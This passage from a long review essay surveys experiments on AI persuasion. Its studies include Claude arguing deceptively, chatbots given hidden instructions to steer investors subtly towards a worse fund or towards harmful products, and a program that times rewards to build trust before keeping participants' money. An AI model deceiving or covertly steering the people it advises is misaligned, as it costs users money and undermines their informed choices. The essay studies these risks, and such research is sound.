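| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

When Claude deceived people, they gave about 15 fewer correct answers in every hundred, roughly twice the drop caused by human deception, and they lost money as a result. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had once stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it later went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it was deceiving people.

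Meta-analyses of older studies have not found that AI persuades people better than humans do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which is practically nothing. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an earlier, larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang. It covered 121 experiments and also found no difference in attitudes or behaviour, though AI was somewhat worse at changing what people intended to do.

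Hölbling and colleagues found no difference on average between AI and human persuasion, but the studies disagreed far more than chance would explain. Their search ended in May 2025, and nine of the 12 comparisons used GPT-4 or an older model. Nearly half of the participants came from a single project, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues. One of its experiments, with 5,267 people, found that a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people as well as a chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but watching a finished advertisement is very different from chatting with a stranger.

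The strongest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set six recent models against five groups of human persuaders on British policy questions. The best debaters, canvassers and tournament contestants could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None | 4.7 |
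| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Best contestants from a persuasion tournament | Top tenth or so of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
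| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

In the main analysis, no individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The conversations were typed and took place between strangers, so the result may not hold for people who talk face to face or with a friend. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which meant the debaters couldn't paste in answers they had prepared.

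### Why chatbots persuade: many claims, quickly

The ban on pasting matters because speed was the AI's main advantage. An elite debater took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower models also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in how much each group persuaded. This correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because a model that writes less also gives people less of everything else. But participants' ratings also suggest that the information mattered. The limit lowered their ratings of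 how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, compared with about 7 points for how well the partner understood them.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, when they randomly assigned different persuasion strategies to the models. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Reframing the issue in terms of the participant's own moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, too, factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 rhetorical strategies, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

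Liu and colleagues have another explanation, at least for Claude. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and persuaders who used more of these words succeeded more often. This doesn't seem to hold generally, because in the 2026 experiments the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

Nobody knows why a large number of claims works so well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities in their 2026 paper: each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that the person finds convincing, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The answer affects whether this is manipulation. Someone who weighs 37 claims and changes their mind has reasoned about them, but a chatbot that produces 37 claims to impress people with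 the number is exploiting a bias.

The claims also become less accurate as their number grows. In the 2025 study, a language model with access to web search checked the claims and rated 81 percent of them as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven claims, would be inaccurate. The average model made between five and six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

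False claims seem to be a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but persuaded people no better. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Accuracy alone doesn't protect people, because a model can pick true facts that suggest a false conclusion. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points.

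None of these experiments tested a promise of money or a remark about the participant's rank by randomly including it in some conversations and leaving it out of otherwise identical ones. The results therefore can't show whether facts, which look like a chatbot's strongest tool here, persuade people more than a promise of gain does. Participants also had very little to gain or lose by agreeing with a stranger about housing policy. Appeals to greed or envy probably work better when the person can get something by agreeing.

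### Does it help to know the person?

A chatbot could also tailor its argument to the person it is talking to, though researchers disagree about how much that helps. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models were good at tailoring persuasive messages to particular audiences and psychological profiles. This was consistent with a widespread fear about microtargeting, the practice of choosing political messages based on personal data.

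Hackenburg and colleagues found very little benefit from personalisation. They gave some models the participant's opening rating and explanation of it. They trained others on conversations labelled with nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to a baseline of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

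One possible reason is that people respond to messages more similarly than marketers assume. As *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out, microtargeting works only if different people respond differently to the same message. If a good statistic about hospital waiting times persuades nearly everybody, choosing a different one for each voter gains little.

The disagreement may also come from differences in what researchers count as personalisation. A written advertisement is the same for everyone unless someone tailors it beforehand, so a study of such messages compares tailoring with none at all. In a conversation, the model can adjust to each reply. If a participant says that she opposes a new rail line because of the cost, the next message can address the cost, even if the model had no information about her in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points is therefore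 the effect of adding advance information to a conversation that already adapts. It is unclear how much the adapting itself contributes to persuasion. Conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a fixed message in their experiments, but the conversations also took longer and contained more information, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction.

Both studies dealt with political opinions and used the sort of personal details that a pollster collects. Such details, for example that someone is 45 and votes Labour, are little help in predicting which argument on rail fares they will accept. An AI could better predict which offer someone might take if it knew that they had lost their job on Monday or envied a brother's salary. The small effect of personalisation in politics is therefore weak evidence about that kind of tailoring.

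### From paid participants to ordinary life

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for it. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks the alarm about AI persuasion overlooks this. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts the laboratory results but calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder.

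A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many people will talk to it. Suppose a campaign sends a chatbot's opening message to 100,000 people and one in a hundred stays for a full conversation. If those 1,000 people move by 10 points, the average across everyone the campaign contacted is a tenth of a point. Reaching people also costs money, even when talking to them is nearly free. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once reaching them is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which makes it cheaper but not dramatically so. The swindler in the previous section, whose costs fell from £5 a conversation to 5 pence, would also have to pay to find victims.

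Vargiu and Nai note that voters in ordinary life meet many contrasting messages and can ignore any of them, whereas most participants in these experiments heard only one advocate. A chatbot's reputation may also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. However, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a chatbot that hid its purpose might meet less resistance.

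Those who worry more reply that many people already give chatbots their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day through assistants, companion apps and customer service. Such content, it says, could become more persuasive as models improve, users come to depend on them and developers train them on users' feedback. The report also says that evidence from real-world settings is limited, and that some theoretical work and simulations suggest the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion will limit the effects.

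Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different persuaders. Simon's objection applies strongly to campaigns and swindlers, who have to find people and keep them talking. It applies much less to the company that runs an assistant, because its users start the conversations themselves, often to ask for advice.

Measuring how long the effects last would help to settle the matter. Most of the shift in the 2026 experiments had gone when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points suggest that people weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Fading protects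 voters, who may not vote for months, but a short-lived effect could still lead someone to send money the same afternoon.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), 14,779 British adults talked to models that asked them to sign real petitions with their name and email address, or to give money to the organisations behind the petitions. The conversations had sizable effects on both signing and giving. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who draw on that work, note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. The best way to change someone's opinion may therefore not be the best way to get their signature or money, and promises and status appeals may have more effect on behaviour than the opinion studies suggest.

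Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether conversation could get people to donate. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, who asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, which comes close to promising a benefit, although the benefit goes to a child and not to the donor. No comparison group talked to a Claude that left this out, so its separate effect is unknown. Participants also felt that Claude had made more use of techniques such as anticipated regret, which means getting people to imagine how they would feel if they didn't give. But they rated Claude higher on everything else too, so the ratings may just show that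 they found it convincing. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, people's actions also did not match the change in their beliefs. The experiment asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theories, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. When the models argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. People may be more careful when a mistake would embarrass them in public. That caution would not protect them from a false promise of money, because they can act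 on it without telling anyone.

There is very little evidence for the third measurement, which covers people who are not paid to talk to a chatbot. The best hint from the laboratory is that participants in the 2025 study kept chatting long after they had earned their fee, but they had already signed up for a survey and set aside the time. A proper test would study people who had opened a chatbot for their own reasons, randomly vary whether it tried to persuade them, and include everyone who closed the window in the average.

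## Experiments in which an AI recommends an investment or a purchase

People can lose money by following a chatbot's advice about savings, and many already ask for such advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54 percent had used AI to find out about investments and 43 percent said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

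In several experiments, a chatbot recommended an investment or a product while pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers varied what the chatbot was trying to sell and sometimes which tactics it could use. None of the three studies described in detail here varied whether the chatbot made a promise, so they are much better evidence about hidden objectives than about promised benefits.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

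Few investment choices have a right answer, because the best fund depends on luck and on how much risk a person likes. Greubel and colleagues designed an online experiment with a choice that does have one. Each of the 2,300 participants received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds, with 400 units worth £1. They made a single decision, which applied to all six rounds, about how many units to put into a fictitious stock index per round. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each round, the index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent and otherwise fell by 10 percent.

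The investors then chose between two providers of a fund that tracked this index. Provider A took 2 units from every contribution and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3 percent.

For almost any contribution, one provider always leaves the investor with more, although the fees look like a trade-off between paying now and paying later. Someone who contributes 40 units a round with Provider A has 38 of them invested and keeps 91 percent of their final value, which is equivalent to investing 34.6 units without fees. With Provider B, the equivalent is 97 percent of 34 units, or 33.0. Both funds hold the same index, so A leaves this investor with more whether the market rises or falls. For someone who contributes 100 units, the equivalents are 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is always better. The two providers are equal at a contribution of about 66.7 units.

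The losing provider is a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. One of its fees is lower, but the investors had no reason to care about anything except the payout. The researchers could therefore mark every choice as right or wrong without knowing how much risk the person would accept.

The researchers let 1,200 of the investors consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. They randomly picked which provider it would promote and told it to steer people subtly, never to mention that it was committed to one provider, and to write no more than three short sentences at a time. The chatbot had the investor's contribution and both providers' fees, but the researchers gave it no arguments or persuasion strategies. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99 percent of the time, so it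 could usually have identified when it was promoting the worse one.

Other investors chatted with a human adviser who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose the provider the adviser was promoting. Another 300 investors had no adviser, and 63.7 percent of them chose the better provider. The table shows the corresponding percentages for investors who had an adviser.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
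|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on one line of its instructions.

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor took the chatbot's advice. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. The researchers expected this to make them sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. One reason may be that investors did not know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so even a suspicious investor could not tell which recommendation to distrust.

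The score of the people without an adviser overstates their skill. Those who contributed at least 67 units, for whom B was better, chose B 88 percent of the time. Those who contributed less, for whom A was better, chose A only 28 percent of the time. Most people picked B regardless of how much they contributed. Greubel and colleagues suggest that they were following the familiar rule of thumb of choosing the fund with the lowest management fee.

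When the chatbot promoted the worse provider to people who had contributed at least 67 units, only 48 percent of them still chose the better one. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial literacy alone may not protect people from biased advice. That may be true, but someone who reaches the right answer by a rule of thumb can't use that rule to judge an argument that it doesn't apply. The experiment doesn't show how often the chatbot would have fooled people who had calculated the answer.

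The mistake also cost little. With average growth in the index, an investor who contributed all 100 units lost about 6 pence by choosing the wrong provider. Few people would spend ten minutes with a calculator to save 6 pence, and it is reasonable to take a plausible adviser's word instead. With real savings, the same error would cost that investor about 2 percent of the final fund, which could be thousands of pounds. Some people would presumably check more carefully then, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

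Comparisons between the groups are less reliable than comparisons within them, because the researchers ran the groups on different days instead of assigning people to them at random. The groups differed somewhat. For example, 38 percent of the people without an adviser came from Africa, compared with 16 percent of those advised by another participant. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. Within each group, the researchers chose at random which provider to promote, so the gap between the two columns of the table is the most reliable result. For the chatbots, that gap is more than 50 points.

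### Why people followed the chatbot more than human advisers

The bank's chatbot steered people more effectively than amateur advisers did, by 9.9 points when both promoted the better provider and by 13.6 points when both promoted the worse one.

The evidence that chatbots sell better than professionals is weaker. Greubel and colleagues recruited 200 people who listed financial adviser as their job, and these did better than the amateurs, especially at selling the worse provider. The chatbots' lead there was only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. The professionals were also typing to strangers with only a few pence at stake, whereas many advisers rely on having known their clients for a long time.

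The transcripts rule out some explanations for the chatbot's lead. Investors didn't talk to it for longer, and most sent a single message, whether to a person or a machine. The chatbot also didn't give them large numbers of facts, as the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments did. Its advice was somewhat longer than the human advice on average, but its replies were limited to three short sentences each. A similar limit eliminated AI's lead over elite debaters, but the human advisers here were mostly amateurs with no time to prepare, so they were easier to beat.

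The chatbot also argued from the fees more often than the human advisers did, in 91 percent of its conversations compared with 81 percent of theirs. The human advisers argued from returns or performance in 59 of 800 conversations, although both funds tracked the same index and so had the same returns before fees. The chatbot did this in one of 1,200. GPT-5 mini sorted the arguments into types, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels in 90 percent of a sample.

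When Greubel and colleagues compared conversations that used the same types of argument, people still followed the chatbot more often, by nearly 10 points, so these differences in argument did not account for its lead.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were machines. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. Among conversations with equal scores, the chatbot's lead fell from 12.2 points to 2.2, which could be due to chance. This shows little more than that persuasive advice persuades people, because the ratings don't identify what made it persuasive. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so its ratings may have favored its own style. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results, which makes this bias less of a concern.

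Investors may also have trusted the chatbot more because they knew it was a machine. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Merkle (2025) in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing, researchers would have to show people the same advice and tell half of them that a person wrote it.

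Investors were almost as satisfied with bad advice as with good advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the chatbot with no stated owner at 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues propose that unusually low ratings could prompt a company to audit its chatbot. But a company would need many ratings to detect a gap this small, and a customer who saw only their own conversation would have nothing to compare it with.

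An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), found that people may not notice this kind of steering when they shop. Greubel and colleagues cite it, along with work by Amit Zac and Michal Gal, as evidence that conversational AI can change both what consumers prefer and what they spend.

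A bank that steered real customers towards a worse fund might well break the law. Greubel and colleagues explain that, under European Union rules, a chatbot is generally giving investment advice if it uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund. The bank must then act in the customer's best interests, as it must when a human adviser makes the recommendation. A chatbot that recommends only a provider, like the one in the experiment, may fall outside those rules. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a retail customer's best interest.

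### Savings, supplements and public policy

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Their chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and tried to influence people on one of three subjects: investments, health supplements or public policy.

In the investment version, the researchers told participants that the study was a test of an AI investment platform. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, £1,000 in Britain, between two funds. In the British and American versions, one fund was steady and might gain 8 percent in a good year or lose 2 percent in a bad one. The other was risky and might gain or lose 25 percent or more. After learning more about the funds, participants divided the money again. Neither fund was clearly worse than the other, so following the AI's advice was not necessarily a mistake.

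A third of the participants learned about the funds by turning over cards with short arguments. Like the chatbot, the cards favoured one fund, with three arguments for it and three against the other. The rest of the participants had at least five exchanges with the chatbot, which had a hidden objective to promote one of the funds. For half of these people, the researchers told the chatbot to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it only the objective and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

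The paper reports its results as odds ratios, including one for people who had no preference or already preferred the fund that the chatbot or the cards promoted. The researchers counted a person's choice as strengthened if they moved at least half of their remaining money into that fund, for example by going from 60 percent to 80 percent or more. Of the 644 people who talked to the chatbot with manipulative instructions, 316 did this and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Of the 588 people who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, but the percentage of people whose choices were strengthened was nearly three times as high with the chatbot (49 percent) as with the cards (17 percent).

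Plain percentages also make the three subjects easier to compare:

| | Cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strengthened their choice or opinion** | | | |
| Investments | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Supplements | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| **Committed money** | | | |
| Investments | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Public policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
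| Supplements | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65 percent of those who talked to the chatbot with manipulative instructions switched most of their money to the fund it promoted, compared with 35 percent of those who read cards.

The effect on whether participants staked real money was much smaller. At the end of the investment task, participants received a bonus of £1 or its local equivalent. They could keep it or stake some or all of it on the portfolio they had just chosen. The researchers said they would replay the portfolio against past market data, and that the staked money could double, stay the same or halve. They admitted afterwards that no replay took place. The chatbot with manipulative instructions raised the share of people who staked money from 52 to 62 percent, an odds ratio of 1.52.

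The two results measure different things, though some of the drop may well come from people being more careful with their own money than with pretend money. People staked the bonus on their own final portfolio, so someone who had rejected the chatbot's advice could also count as staking. The bet was also a good one. If doubling and halving were equally likely, a £1 stake would return £1.25 on average. The result shows that talking to the chatbot made people somewhat more willing to put money on their decision, perhaps because they felt better informed, but it doesn't show that they lost money by trusting it.

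In the supplement task, participants compared two invented products, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and one that works slowly with few side effects. The chatbot with manipulative instructions seems at first to have failed, because participants were about as likely to strengthen their preference with it as with the cards (odds ratio 1.04). They were less likely to do so with the chatbot that the researchers told not to deceive than with the cards (odds ratio 0.73).

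The table suggests, however, that the manipulative chatbot's odds ratio was much lower for supplements because the cards were much more effective in that task. The chatbot strengthened the preferences of 59 percent of people in the supplement task, compared with 49 percent in the investment task. The investment cards summarised analysts' views, while the supplement cards carried invented reviews from a focus group, including one headed "Out cold in 15 minutes!" An odds ratio near 1 therefore means that the chatbot was about as persuasive as those reviews.

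Akbulut and colleagues point out that the cards were unusually effective in this task. They also suspect that safety training made Gemini less engaging on health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than on the other subjects. Both explanations may be right. Every participant either read one-sided cards or talked to a one-sided chatbot, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds without either, and the odds ratios can't show which subject people are most easily persuaded about. The figures also pool three countries whose results differed considerably.

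The public policy results resemble those of the political experiments in the previous section. The chatbot was moderately better than the cards at strengthening and reversing opinions, and somewhat better at getting people to sign a petition. The rise in donations could have been due to chance.

### Counting manipulative messages

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the chatbot tried to manipulate people. They had another language model check its messages for the eight manipulative cues listed in the first section, which include false promises. When the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its messages contained at least one cue. When it had only its hidden objective and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8 percent still did.

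The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. There, one version of the chatbot used cues in more than three times as many messages as the other, but the two were about equally good at strengthening opinions and getting donations.

The instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who strengthened their choice from 42 to 49 percent in the investment task and from 50 to 59 percent in the supplement task. Chance alone would not easily produce either difference. But the instruction didn't clearly increase the share of people who switched funds or staked their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how often it succeeds, and that researchers should measure the two separately.

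People were less likely to change their opinion in conversations where the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it spoke badly of outsiders or cast doubt on what people around the participant were saying. No cue was clearly linked to signing a petition or donating. These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the chatbot may have used them when someone was already resisting.

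The counts are approximate. The model that looked for cues agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but with ordinary readers on only 57 percent of difficult ones. Experts and ordinary readers also often disagreed among themselves about the difficult cases, so part of the problem is deciding what counts as, for example, an unfair appeal to fear.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had not checked the accuracy of their cue counter on the others. This is the main problem for the question of promises, since a chatbot that argues about gig workers or high-speed rail has little to promise the person it is talking to. A chatbot that recommends a risky fund can easily tell someone that they will double their money, and the chatbot had its largest effects in that task. False promises may have helped persuade the 49 percent who strengthened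 their choice of fund, but it is equally possible that the chatbot made none and succeeded by explaining how the funds worked.

Even a count of false promises in the investment conversations wouldn't show whether the promises led people to move more of their money. The AI might have made them to people who had shown interest in getting rich and would have been easier to persuade anyway.

### Whether psychological tactics add anything

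*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden objective is more effective when it also has a set of tactics. The 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations. Some were financial, such as choosing a product to buy, and others were emotional, such as handling a conflict.

Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial situations, the harmful options were a product that did not exist, one that exceeded the person's needs, and one that would make the person dependent on it. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot, and then rated them again.

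The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The neutral one tried to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden objective to push the user towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of objective and a list of established manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, people who talked to the manipulative chatbots were much more likely to shift towards a harmful option than people who talked to the neutral one:

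| | Hidden objective only | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Financial choices | Odds ratio 5.24 | Odds ratio 7.96 |
| Emotional choices | Odds ratio 5.52 | Odds ratio 5.71 |

(An earlier version gives percentages, but these disagree with each other. It puts the share of the neutral group that shifted towards harm in financial choices at 35.8 percent in the summary and 28.3 percent in the results.)

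Sabour and colleagues report no clear evidence that tactics made the chatbot more effective overall, although the odds ratio in the financial row is higher with tactics. Odds ratios make the difference look larger than it is. If 30 percent of people shifted towards harm after talking to the neutral chatbot, an odds ratio of 5.24 would mean that 69 percent did so with the manipulative chatbot, and 7.96 would mean that 77 percent did so with the one that had tactics. The study had six groups of about 39 people each, and a difference of eight points between groups that small can easily be due to chance. Tactics might have a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

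It is also possible that tactics really do add little. A language model has learned from a vast amount of advertising, sales advice and ordinary persuasion, so it may not need a list of techniques to push a product. Akbulut's chatbot used manipulative cues in 8.8 percent of its messages without being told to.

The third chatbot also chose mild tactics. In the earlier version of the paper, its most common tactic was pleasure induction, or making a choice sound enjoyable, which it used in 30 percent of its financial messages and 46 percent of its emotional ones. In the financial situations, it also often changed the subject or offered justifications, but it rarely made up information or claimed that time was running out. A chatbot that makes a product sound enjoyable and explains why it is a good buy may be hard to tell apart from one that has only been told to sell it.

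Tactics may also make people suspicious. In the earlier version, 29 percent of the people who discussed financial choices with the chatbot that had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 percent for the chatbot with only a hidden objective. If some people followed the advice because of the tactics and others rejected it because they noticed them, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Most people in every group still called their chatbot helpful.

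All these choices were hypothetical and had low stakes. Participants didn't pay for the products, so the study can't show how many would have bought them. They also couldn't read reviews or wait until the next day, as shoppers do before spending a lot. Anyone who tried to look up the made-up product would have found that it didn't exist. In an imaginary situation, it also makes sense to accept what the assistant says about a product as part of the story, because participants have no other information.

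These limits don't account for the main result, because the people who talked to the neutral chatbot faced the same imaginary situations and also had nothing to lose, yet they shifted towards harm much less often. The size of the effect outside the laboratory remains uncertain. Greubel and colleagues found a large effect with real payments, but only pennies were at stake.

### Hidden objectives and promises

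The three studies used different models and different kinds of choice, but in each one a chatbot given little more than a hidden objective could change what many people chose. Its operators didn't need to understand psychology. Greubel's team named a provider and told the chatbot to steer people towards it subtly. Akbulut's team even told one version of its chatbot not to deceive anyone.

But a chatbot with a hidden objective still has to persuade people through what it writes, and in these experiments the researchers mostly let it decide what to write. It may have made promises that nobody told it to make. A finding that hidden objectives are sufficient is therefore compatible with promises being very effective or useless.

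In Greubel's transcripts, the chatbot almost never told people that they would earn higher returns, yet it was more persuasive than human advisers who sometimes did. This suggests that a chatbot can steer people into a bad investment without promising them large gains.

Whether the chatbot did this without promising anything depends on how one classifies an argument about fees. Suppose it tells an investor who contributes 100 units that Provider A's low commission will leave them with more money. That promise is false, because Provider B would pay this investor more however the market performs, but someone sorting the transcripts would classify it as an argument about fees. The chatbot could also have said only that A charges a lower commission, which is true, and left the investor to draw the wrong conclusion. The published counts don't separate these two cases.

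If the chatbot did make such promises, it probably helped that they were small, because people are more suspicious of an offer to double their money than of a slightly lower fee. A small promise is also not worth the trouble of checking, at least when the difference is 6 pence. A company with millions of customers could still earn a lot from advice that costs each of them too little to notice.

Researchers could test what effect promises have by repeating Greubel's experiment with two chatbots that share a hidden objective, only one of which tells investors that they will end up with more money. So far, the only cause the experiment has clearly identified is the instruction to favour one provider. Naming the other provider in the chatbot's instructions was enough to make it a good adviser, whereas a rule against extravagant promises would have changed almost nothing about its behaviour.

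## Experiments in which an AI sets the rewards or advises cheating for gain

A program that controls payments can give people money, not just promise it, and can choose when they get it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program and used it to steer people in simple computer games without sending them any messages. Only cents were at stake, and the games were far simpler than most real decisions, so the study is best read as an early proof of concept.

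### Steering choices with one-cent rewards

The researchers first recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a small neural network to predict a player's next move from earlier moves and rewards. A second program played against this imitation player, choosing when to reward it and scoring whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. By trial and error, the second program learned which rewards worked best. This took at least 100,000 training steps, which would have been too slow with real people.

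In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent each time they saw a smiley face. Before each choice, an AI program decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't assign more rewards to the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if the program had no influence.

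The program did this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Once a player had settled on the target, the program could use up the other square's rewards without the player noticing. If the player strayed, it briefly put rewards on the target more often.

These tactics relied on a good model of how people learn. When the researchers trained the program against a standard learning algorithm instead, it got simulated human players to choose the target only 58 percent of the time.

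The game doesn't show that steering made anyone poorer, because someone who clicked the same square throughout would have earned 25 cents whichever square it was. The players responded sensibly to the rewards they saw, but the program had picked which rewards they would see. This is manipulation on Klenk's definition, because the program chose rewards for their effect and disregarded whether those rewards showed the player which square was better.

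Another of the three games involved no rewards for the player's choices. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The program could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no data on each person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average when the program chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The result is evidence about timing and attention, and has little to do with gain.

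### Building trust with real payments

The third game most resembles a swindle. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some to the program. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the program determined how much of the tripled sum to return.

Suppose a cautious participant sends 4 units, which become 12. If the program returns 75 percent, the participant gets back 9, a profit of 5. In a later round, the encouraged participant sends all 20 units, which become 60. The program can then return nothing, and the participant loses the 20.

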